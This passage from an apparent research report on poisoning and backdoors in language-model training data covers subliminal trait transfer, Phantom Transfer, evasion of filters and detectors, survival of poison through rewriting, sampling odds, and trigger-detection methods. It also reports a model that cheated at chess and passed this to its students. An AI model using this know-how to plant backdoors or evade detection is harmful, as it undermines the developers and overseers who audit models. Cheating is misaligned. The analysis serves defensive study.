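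Reviewers would do better to sort the new documents by source, contributor and date added, then look for unusual groups. This requires document identifiers that last through the pipeline. Kraus and colleagues kept the identifiers and source information when they translated their corpus, so a reader can trace each German document back to its English original. Changing one setting at a time would also help, since a large, legitimate update could otherwise hide a smaller one. The comparison can show which documents gained exposure, but someone still has to judge whether they are harmful.

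The records should describe the data the model was actually trained on. The data mixes that the Olmo 3 team released are reconstructions of what its training runs sampled. A developer that logs document identifiers during training wouldn't have to reconstruct the mix during an investigation.

### How much does deduplication help?

Deduplication makes it harder to increase a model's exposure to a document by adding copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites work in which models trained without deduplication produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained with it.

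Deduplication doesn't limit how many times a model trains on a document, because developers usually choose source weights afterwards. The Olmo 3 team, for example, removed accidental repeats so that it could later repeat its best documents on purpose. Deduplication also can't remove copies that an insider adds after it has run.

Deduplication also works poorly against rewording. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books containing ten copies of made-up passages, each about 100 tokens long. They measured how well they could tell these passages from ones the model hadn't seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for exact copies, 0.87 for copies with four tokens changed, and 0.59 for a single copy. Common deduplication methods can miss such near-copies, and documents that express the same idea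 in entirely different words are even harder to match.

The trigger documents in the main pretraining experiments were already varied, so removing exact duplicates would have left most of them in place.

Searching for near-copies can still give reviewers leads, though many near-copies will be innocent. In the Pile, a widely used public corpus, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated passages also had a version with at most four tokens changed. A second check for exact copies, run on the final training files, would be easier to interpret. It would catch copies that someone added after the first check, provided the developer had recorded which repeats it intended.

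## Can synthetic training data pass hidden traits from one model to another?

Developers do much of the rewording in a modern corpus deliberately, by having earlier models write or rewrite text for the next one. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) break down the mid-training mix of their Loopie models, 1.26 trillion tokens taken entirely from Nvidia's published Nemotron datasets.

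| Source | Tokens | Share | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in the style of fine-tuning data | 351 billion | 27.8% | Mostly models, with some curated examples |
| Science, coding, encyclopedia and textbook material | 277 billion | 21.9% | Models |
| Code | 262 billion | 20.7% | Programmers, plus model-written dialogues and rewritten code |
| Reworded web pages | 222 billion | 17.6% | People, then a model |
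| Mathematics web pages | 126 billion | 10.0% | People |
| Other web pages | 25 billion | 2.0% | People, partly in translation |

Text that models wrote or reworded outright makes up 39.5% of the mix. Adding the question-and-answer data raises the share to about 67%, excluding the model-written part of the code. This is one recipe, and other developers may use much less.

Someone who controls the model that generates synthetic data, or its instructions, can therefore affect billions of tokens without writing any documents. A reviewer who reads the output may not see anything wrong with it.

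### A preference carried by lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

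*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was strong and consistent in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In the open models that Cloud and colleagues tried, it appeared for only four animals.

The theoretical argument depends on the shared starting point. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, a student that imitates a teacher with the same initial weights moves in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simple case shows why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output then changes by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce its squared distance from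 the teacher's outputs, its weights move by

$$\Delta_S = \eta \sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \sum_x \lVert J(x)\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inputs can be about anything, as long as the trait slightly changes the teacher's answers to them.

This covers small changes and a single step. It gives the direction in which the student moves, but not whether it moves far enough to show the trait. The animal experiments also gave the teacher its trait through an instruction, not a change of weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a way to connect the two by treating the instruction as roughly equivalent to adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity. Traits that researchers couldn't induce by adding such a direction, including a love of raccoons or frogs,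 didn't transfer either.

### Do the two models have to share a starting point?

If the two models start from different weights, they respond differently to the same change, and the guarantee no longer holds. Transfer could still happen, but Cloud and colleagues found none from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training another copy of the model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers reached 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

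Tang and colleagues tested the condition more systematically, using small models that share only part of their history. They compared each student with controls that had learned from a teacher without the trait. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median rise in those cases.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
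|---|---|---|
| Everything (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Neither weights nor design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The two models therefore don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is far stronger when they do. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their language ability.

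Some of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, and these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia. In OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%, so a defender can't rely on number counts alone.

### Does it need special training conditions?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is mostly a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. If they were right, mid-training would be fairly safe, because developers train all the weights at that stage.

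Later work undercuts that conclusion. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief's team used one learning rate for every size of add-on. When each size had a suitable rate, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat in 87% of single answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 different lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full training too.

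Repeating examples passed on the preference less effectively than adding new ones. Students with larger add-ons that trained on 10,000 lists 40 times still showed less of the preference than those that trained on 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a small set of lists, but that with many different lists it is simpler to learn whatever produced them, including the preference.

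Mid-training data can include many different examples. At roughly 50 tokens per list, 500,000 lists come to about 25 million tokens, or 0.002% of a mix the size of Loopie's. This compares only volume, since Feng's student models trained only on these lists.

Nief and colleagues' other objection, that the effect depends heavily on context, is stronger. One student model named the teacher's animal, a wolf, in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. This dependence could weaken the effect of mid-training documents, which rarely look like the conversations that users later have. However, Tang's models picked up preferences without any chat training.

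### Backdoors in unrelated data

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a backdoor can pass between models in the same way as a simple, harmless trait like a love of cats. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. It then wrote lists of numbers that contained no names and no French. Student models trained on these lists responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none of the prompts with men's names or no name. Searching the training data for the trigger could not have revealed this backdoor, as with the indirect triggers in *Winter Soldier*.

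These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the text alone. A student that saw only the text needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This weaker result is more relevant to mid-training data, which is normally just text.

In another test that also used probabilities, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does in practice.

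Checking how training data affects a model might reveal a hidden trait that reading the data doesn't. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes such data would cause are correlated with the direction they had used to give the teacher its trait. A developer looking for an unknown trait wouldn't have that direction to compare against.

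### *Phantom Transfer*: ordinary answers, different models

*Phantom Transfer*, first released in February 2026, used data that more closely resembles real training data. The student models trained on short answers to ordinary instructions, such as unit conversions and brief explanations. The answers came from a teacher model with a hidden liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and contained no open reference to it.

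The teachers were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students were the same two models plus GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2-13B. The liking transferred in nearly every combination, including from Gemma to GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data was ineffective. Three more students picked up a liking for Reagan or Catholicism, but the rates ranged from 6% to 96%.

The researchers then tried 11 defences that filter or alter the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, in that order, named the target as their favourite in single answers after training on Gemma's data. The informed judge was a model that had been told the target and how the attack worked. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target.

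| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by informed judge | Every answer reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64%, 66% | 66%, 46% | 44%, 32% |
| Reagan | 80%, 78% | 64%, 68% | 60%, 24% |
| Stalin | 33%, 59% | 22%, 55% | 8%, 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50%, 36% | 56%, 32% | 44%, 52% |

The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the data, though all of it was poisoned. A less informed version had flagged 7.8% of clean data. Filters based on word counts or numerical representations of the text did no better. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the pro-Stalin attack but not the other three.

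Averaged over the eight cases, rewording cut the rate from 58% to 36%. *Phantom Transfer* describes the reductions as marginal, which understates them, but rewording is still far from solving the problem.

The preference passed readily between unrelated models, even though subliminal learning through numbers is weak between such models. The wording of the answers may explain the difference. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up studies which found that the answers contain faint traces of the preference, and that people and models can often identify it by reading the data. For instance, some answers that the informed judge removed from the pro-British set used British turns of phrase. Different models learn similar associations from similar text, so a signal in the wording can pass between them without shared weights. If this explanation is right, a reviewer is more likely to notice the preference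 across a whole dataset than in any one answer.

The researchers also built a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan made the students more likely to favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned. Asking a model directly about its preferences exposed the plain version every time, but worked much less well on the backdoored one.

### What rewriting removes

Rewriting is also a routine step in making synthetic data, and Graf and colleagues tested how it affects poison planted in web pages. They took 257 to 310 poisoned documents of each kind that had passed their quality filters and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

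| Planted text | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 70.0% of the answers, but 6.7% of the triggers |
| Claims that one company or product is better | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document experiments. It also removes most rare-string triggers. At a survival rate of 6.7%, an attacker would need about 3,700 documents for 250 to keep their trigger, but only about 380 for 250 to keep a claim written in fluent prose. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison stated a rule in ordinary prose, so it might survive as well as these claims did, but nobody has tested that.

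Graf and colleagues used one rewriting prompt and didn't train models on the rewritten text. The protection also disappears if an insider controls the rewriting model.

### Would this work in mid-training?

Dilution is the main reason for doubt. Most of these experiments fine-tuned a finished chat model on data from a single teacher, whereas several models and many people wrote Loopie's mix. In *Phantom Transfer*, the effect depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. Training on 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share. The results differ perhaps because a general preference has no trigger, so every clean answer competes with it.

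A trigger may make dilution less of an obstacle, as in the experiments where closely matching clean data strengthened a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues also found that adding unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Different starting weights also offer some protection. Loopie's developers trained it from scratch, although it uses Qwen3's tokeniser and nearly the same design, and Qwen3 generated part of its data. Signals that depend on shared weights should mostly fail to transfer to Loopie, but signals in the wording could still get through. A developer loses this protection if it generates mid-training data with a fine-tuned copy of the base model it is training.

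The timing of mid-training helps the attacker. When Tang and colleagues repeated their number test on saved copies of small Pythia models, transfer was weak early in pretraining and rose sharply later. Mid-training comes after that rise. Gao and colleagues also kept the learning rate at its peak throughout mid-training so that the model would learn as much as possible from this data, which would include any hidden traits. But they then trained Loopie on another 2 trillion tokens of instructions and reasoning. None of the transfer experiments included ordinary post-training of the student afterwards, so it's unknown how much of a hidden trait would remain.

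A proper test would repeat a realistic mid-training stage from one base model, training all the weights on tens of billions of tokens. Several models would write the synthetic part of the data, and one of them would have a hidden trait. Researchers should vary that model's share of the mix separately from the number of documents it writes, because existing results conflict on which matters. They should also compare a generator built on the same base model with one built on an unrelated model, and compare each with a trait-free version answering the same prompts.

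The researchers should run the generated text through the usual filters before training, and look for the trait before and after post-training. They would need several runs of each kind, since Dubiński and colleagues' three backdoored students answered in French to between 15.0% and 38.8% of triggered prompts despite being trained in the same way. The Olmo 3 mid-training mix would be a reasonable place to start because it is public and fairly small.

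## How much of the data does anyone check, and what can checking find?

No developer can read its whole corpus. Ten trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion words, so at 250 words a minute one person would need 500 million hours, or about 250,000 working years. Even the 100-billion-token Olmo 3 mid-training mix would take 2,500 working years. Anyone looking for trigger documents therefore has to read a sample, scan the text with software, or look for a backdoor in the finished model.

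### What people read by hand

A few builders of open corpora report how much they read. HPLT 3.0, a public collection from a European research consortium, has about 30 trillion tokens in 29 billion documents. Native or fluent speakers inspected random samples in 23 of its nearly 200 languages, reading 50 to 1,000 documents per language and 348 on average (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, *HPLT 3.0*, 2025). They read about 8,000 documents in all, or one in every 3.6 million. For the previous version, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes samples in 22 languages, with 50 documents per language from each of four groups of crawls, or about 4,400 in all.

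The HPLT 3.0 inspectors looked for pornography, text in the wrong language, leftover page clutter, and unnatural text such as keyword lists or obvious machine translation. Samples of this size work well for defects that affect several percent of the documents. They showed that about two-thirds or more of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. But they would almost certainly miss a few hundred planted documents, and a fluent manual page with one false statement doesn't fit any of the four categories. The inspectors also disagreed about what counted as a defect. One of the two Czech inspectors marked 34% of the texts as unnatural, and the other marked 1%.

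Some large defects go unnoticed because nobody has looked for them. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public corpus whose builders had said they couldn't test every language individually. The team gave an AI agent read-only database tools and a budget of 300 documents per run, and asked it to find systematic defects without telling it which ones to look for. Three runs cost less than $3 each, and all three found the same machine-generated content farm. It accounted for 1.4 million of the 26.5 million documents and 12.3% of the words, and most of it would have passed stricter filters too.

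The farm's operators ran the websites themselves, so they got in far more text than the comment posters in Graf and colleagues' estimate could. But the farm was easy to find once someone looked. Its pages sat on thousands of addresses under two hosting domains, so a simple count by address exposed them. The smallest defect that any run found covered about 32,000 documents. A set of 250 trigger documents would make up 0.001% of the Slovak corpus, and a count by address would not reveal them if they came from many different sites.

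### The odds of drawing a trigger document

If $k$ of the $N$ documents in a corpus are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ documents includes at least one of them with probability

$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{k} \approx 1-e^{-kn/N}.$$

The table uses 250 trigger documents and an assumed average of 1,000 tokens per document, which is close to the averages in HPLT 3.0. A person reads a document of that length in about three minutes.

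| What reviewers sample | Number of documents | Chance that 10,000 documents include a trigger document | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Time to read that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corpus of 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion | 0.025% | 120 million | 3,000 working years |
| A mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens | 100 million | 2.5% | 1.2 million | 30 working years |
| A change that adds 1 billion tokens | 1 million | 92% | 12,000 | 15 working weeks |

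Reading a sample of 10,000 documents would take one person about three months, and is more than Oepen and colleagues' inspectors read across all their languages. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a sample that size would almost certainly contain none of the planted documents.

These are the chances that the sample includes a trigger document. The reader still has to notice it, and people were very bad at spotting the grammatical triggers described earlier. If a reader recognises only one trigger document in ten, the sample has to be about ten times as large to give the same chance of finding one.

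More demanding backdoors are easier to find by sampling because they need more poisoned documents. If a reliable harmful command needs 500,000 poisoned documents (the number in Hu and colleagues' main runs) in a corpus of 10 billion, a sample of 10,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60,000 has a 95% chance. Hand sampling therefore gives some protection against large amounts of poison, but almost none against a few hundred documents in a full pretraining corpus.

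### False alarms

Software can read every document, but poisoned documents are so rare that even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 billion documents raises 10 million false alarms. Even if it also caught all 250 trigger documents, only one flagged document in 40,000 would be poisoned, and reading all the flagged documents would take 250 working years. For half of its alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one clean document in 40 million.

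The same classifier is far more useful on less data. In the 100-billion-token mix, it would raise 100,000 false alarms, which a team of ten could read in about three months. In the one-million-document change, it would raise 1,000 false alarms, so one alarm in five would be real, and one person could read all the alarms in under two weeks.

However, nobody has to read the flagged documents, because the developer can delete them all. In their stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that contained at least two terms from their word list. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities, so losing 0.1% would hardly matter. False alarms are therefore mainly a problem for someone who wants to know whether an attack took place and who was behind it.

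The bigger worry for a developer that deletes flagged documents is what the classifier misses. If it removes half of 250 trigger documents, 125 remain, which is about the number at which the backdoor began to take effect in Souly and colleagues' two largest models. An insider who knows the classifier can also plant twice as many documents. Deletion can destroy the evidence unless the developer keeps the removed files.

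Detectors for unknown poison seem to miss a lot, even in small datasets. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attack in which users contribute training examples designed to make a model reveal other users' examples. The default set-up added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones. The best of several filtering methods scored 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms, so it missed most of the poisoned examples. This attack isn't the usual kind of backdoor, but the poison should have been much easier to find than in pretraining, since about one example in 50 was poisoned. The filters tried against *Phantom Transfer* mostly failed too.

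### What improves the odds

Checking only what has changed helps the most, as the last row of the table shows, because the same 250 documents are hidden among far fewer clean ones. It requires a trusted earlier version and a reliable record of each change, which the section on change control covers. An insider can make reviewers read more by spreading the documents over many changes. If 250 changes, each the size of the one in the table, contained one trigger document apiece, reading 1% of every change would still give a 92% chance of drawing at least one, but reviewers would have to read 2.5 million documents instead of 10,000.

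Grouping documents also helps by combining weak signals. A detector that flagged 30% of poisoned documents and 10% of clean ones would be useless for judging a single document. But if the 250 trigger documents ended up in one group, the detector would flag about 75 of them, compared with about 25, give or take five, in a clean group of the same size, so the poisoned group would stand out clearly.

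This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. A detector that misclassifies one page of a legal archive will probably misclassify the rest. Grouping also works only if it puts the trigger documents together. Near-duplicate search can group documents written from one template, but the poison in the main experiments was too varied for this method. Grouping by contributor or date, as suggested earlier, might still work.

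Language models can read more text than people can, but the cost depends on how much they read. Šuppa and colleagues estimated that classifying the Slovak corpus with a language model would cost $3.42 per thousand documents, or about $0.47 at raw token prices. The table applies those two prices to the three datasets above.

| What the model reads | Cost at the two prices |
|---|---|
| 10 billion documents | $4.7 million to $34 million |
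| 100 million documents | $47,000 to $342,000 |
| 1 million documents | $470 to $3,400 |

The model read only the first 400 characters of each document, roughly a tenth of a 1,000-token document, so reading documents in full would cost several times more. A large developer could still afford that for a mid-training mix, and the cost would be trivial for a single change. At those scales, cost is a smaller obstacle than getting the model to recognise trigger documents while raising few enough false alarms for someone to follow up.

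An approach that takes less compute is to have the model look for defects and turn what it finds into permanent tests. In the Slovak audit, the agent wrote a short database rule for each defect, and a native speaker then labelled a blinded sample of the documents the rules selected. The labels supported six of the seven rules. All seven ran over the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds because they used information stored during earlier processing, such as web addresses and language scores.

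The agent wasn't better at finding defects, so most of the benefit came from the reusable tests and exact counts. The same model without tools found more confirmed defects, at less than half the cost, when it was shown 300 documents selected by a simple rule. For security, such rules are best at stopping a known problem from returning, but a new trigger planted by an insider wouldn't match any of them.

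### Testing the finished model

After training, the defender has one model to examine, so the size of the corpus no longer matters. The defender instead has to search through possible prompts or find traces of the backdoor inside the model.

The largest organised effort was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2019. Research teams built detectors and tested them on models the organisers had kept hidden, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard. The programme focused on checking models after training, without controlling or knowing the training data. It did not cover methods for finding poison in a corpus.

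In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues compare two strategies for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has comparable clean models, but it becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. Techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, and no team could remove a backdoor and be certain that the model was clean.

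Other results point to the same problem with scale. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites work in which weight analysis perfectly distinguished poisoned from clean add-ons for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The paper also cites a public contest in which methods for recovering triggers from a Pythia model found about 16% of them, no better than sampling sentences at random.

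#### *ToxScreen*

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest test so far for current language models. It includes about 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The triggers included single words, phrases, a slang style and a person as a topic. Each configuration also had a clean control model.

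The defender in this test has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a trusted clean model. A companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, justifies withholding the training data partly on the grounds that it is "easy" to check, so an attacker would probably delete the evidence. Given the sampling odds, checking a pretraining corpus is probably hard. Withholding the data is still reasonable, because an insider may be able to delete files after training, and an outside auditor may never have had them.

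The simplest method was the most successful. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. It then ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that build a prompt step by step using the model's gradients never recovered the trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks, which make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

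The figure of 14 out of 28 overstates how well a defender would do, because a defender would not normally have the trigger on the list or know where in the prompt to put it. Ranking first also doesn't always mean much. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates already changed the answer. In another model, so many tokens worked as jailbreaks that the real trigger ranked 345th.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly each candidate disconnected the behaviour from the weights that normally control it. Most jailbreaks disconnected it less strongly than the planted triggers did. In the companion post, a search based on this measure recovered 42% of the triggers.

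Poisoning also had side effects: some backdoored models became easy to jailbreak in general, and scores on a truthfulness test shifted by up to 10 percentage points. Such changes could warn a defender who hasn't found the trigger. But the team considers its backdoors unrealistically crude, and models this damaged would probably never reach users. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, by comparison, scored almost the same as the clean one on standard benchmarks.

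#### Reconstructing the trigger

Hughes and colleagues warn in the companion post that an open-ended search for backdoors would raise too many false alarms, because models respond to countless harmless cues, such as a request to answer in Spanish. The warning is fair, but their conclusion that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose is too strong, since three other methods have found backdoors without this knowledge.

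The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, described earlier, draws out memorised poison by giving the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. It collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings and tests whether strings that recur in them have three effects that triggers tend to have:

- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
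- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from the usual answer.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several and notes that it works best when the backdoor always gives the same reply.

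Khilar's method reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect with the base model it came from, and gives each token $t$ a score $s_t$ for how strongly the changed weights respond to it. Raw scores are nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of one model tend to strengthen the same tokens. Khilar therefore measures how unusual the score is compared with clean fine-tuned versions:

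$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of that token's score among the clean versions. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the token with the highest $z_t$ was part of the trigger.

Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. One left the early layers untouched during training and filled them with misleading changes, and the other trained the model to keep the score low. Both need control over training, which an insider who can only add documents doesn't have, though an engineer who can edit the training code might.

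The table compares these methods with the earlier one from Haselhorst and colleagues, which looks for prompts where the suspect model differs from a clean imitation of it.

| Method | What the defender needs besides the suspect's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trying candidate tokens (Hughes) | The behaviour to look for, and a list that contains the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
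| Searching the model's memory (Bullwinkel) | Nothing about the trigger or behaviour, but the model must have memorised its poison | 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Comparing weights (Khilar) | The clean base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 on two models with under 400 million parameters |
| Comparing internal activity (Haselhorst) | A clean model, and test prompts that come close to the trigger | Top-ten lists scored 0.30 to 0.80 for eight backdoors, where 1 is perfect and random order gives about 0.02 |

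Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of test prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups that came close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups, which is plausible for common topics but less so for obscure ones.

#### Would these methods work on pretraining poison?

Nearly all the backdoors in these tests came from fine-tuning or later training, so the detection rates may not apply to backdoors planted earlier. The problem is clearest for Khilar's method, which needs a clean version of the model for comparison. If the poison was in the pretraining corpus, the base model has the backdoor too, and the developer has no clean version. A developer worried about mid-training could compare saved copies from before and after that stage, but nobody seems to have tested this.

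The memory scanner may also work less well on poison planted in pretraining data. Its test models were fine-tuned on the poison until training converged, whereas a pretraining run may include each trigger document only once, which is rarely enough for memorisation. The markers that draw out fine-tuning examples might not draw out a web page. Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoor showed little memorisation, as described earlier, although their method could amplify what there was.

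*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) did study a backdoor from pretraining, a trigger that switches the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model from English to French. The model assembles the trigger in the first 10% to 20% of its layers, then carries the signal in a form separate from its normal representation of which language it is using. A defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would therefore miss it. Hughes and colleagues found something similar with refusals. The part of the model's activity that normally accompanies refusing did not differ usefully between most backdoored and clean models. Knowing what a backdoor does may therefore not help much in finding it inside the model.

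Theory gives some reason to think that poisoned data is easier to find than other kinds of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, according to Khilar, that an attacker who sets a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, at least in some simple networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions. Kaneko argues that an attacker who only supplies training data is more limited, because the network has to learn to recognise the trigger during training, and a defender with the weights can then reconstruct what it learned. An insider who adds documents is in this weaker position. But a trigger that a defender could reconstruct in principle may still take too much computation to find in a large model.

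### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

An investigation can also start from a bad response and work back to the documents behind it, but someone first has to catch a prompt that triggers the backdoor. Anthropic reported in 2024 that very simple probes, which read a model's internal activity just before it answers, could separate triggering prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in its sleeper-agent models. The probes needed only one pair of opposite answers to a single question as training data. Similar monitoring could save suspicious prompts for investigators, though real triggers would be so rare in normal use that false alarms would again be a problem.

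A text search isn't enough if the trigger is a style or topic, or if the investigator knows only the bad response. Training data attribution is meant for these cases. It estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular output.

The basic idea is simple. Let $L(d)$ be the model's prediction error on a training document $d$, and $L(y)$ its error on the bad output $y$. A training step on $d$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(d)$, so it changes the error on the output by about

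$$\Delta L(y) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(d)\cdot\nabla L(y).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document made the output more likely. But calculating a gradient for each of 10 billion documents takes a lot of compute.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then measure how the error on each training document changes. For a small step, that change depends on the same product of gradients, but the investigator only has to run the model on each document. Running a model on a text takes about a third of the computing power of training on it. Comparing the two copies across a whole corpus would therefore still take at least two-thirds as much computing power as the original training run, so an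 investigator would need to narrow the search first.

Attribution can work very well on a small scale. In one test, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, a method that compares the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Standard gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. But one example in 20 was poisoned in this test, whereas 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 billion would be one in 40 million.

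*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies the idea to code assistants, tracing a reported malicious suggestion back to the training files responsible. Relying on such reports is realistic, since users or security researchers may well notice malicious code before the developer does.

*DataDignity* (2026) is the closest test for poison that states a rule in ordinary prose, as Hu and colleagues' most effective documents do. Its researchers continued pretraining several models on invented encyclopedia articles, then asked the models questions and tried to identify the article behind each answer. They included decoys that covered the same topic but lacked the key facts, so that a method couldn't score well just by matching topics. When the questions were disguised in ways that resemble jailbreaks, the team's trained scorer ranked the right article in the top ten more often than the best alternative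 did, by an average of 13.2 percentage points.

*DebugLM* (2026) warns that attribution becomes unstable when a model goes through several training stages with different data and goals. Every commercial assistant is trained this way, and a backdoor from pretraining would have to be traced through all the later stages. The paper proposes instead teaching the model during training to associate each kind of data with a tag for its source, so that the model carries a record of where its behaviour came from. This could narrow an investigation to one source if the tags are correct, but an insider who can mislabel a source could send investigators to the wrong one.

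## What does the xz Utils backdoor show about insiders?

All of these methods depend on somebody deciding to look. The best-documented case of a trusted contributor planting a backdoor is xz Utils, which is ordinary software rather than a model. The search in that case began because an engineer was measuring something else.

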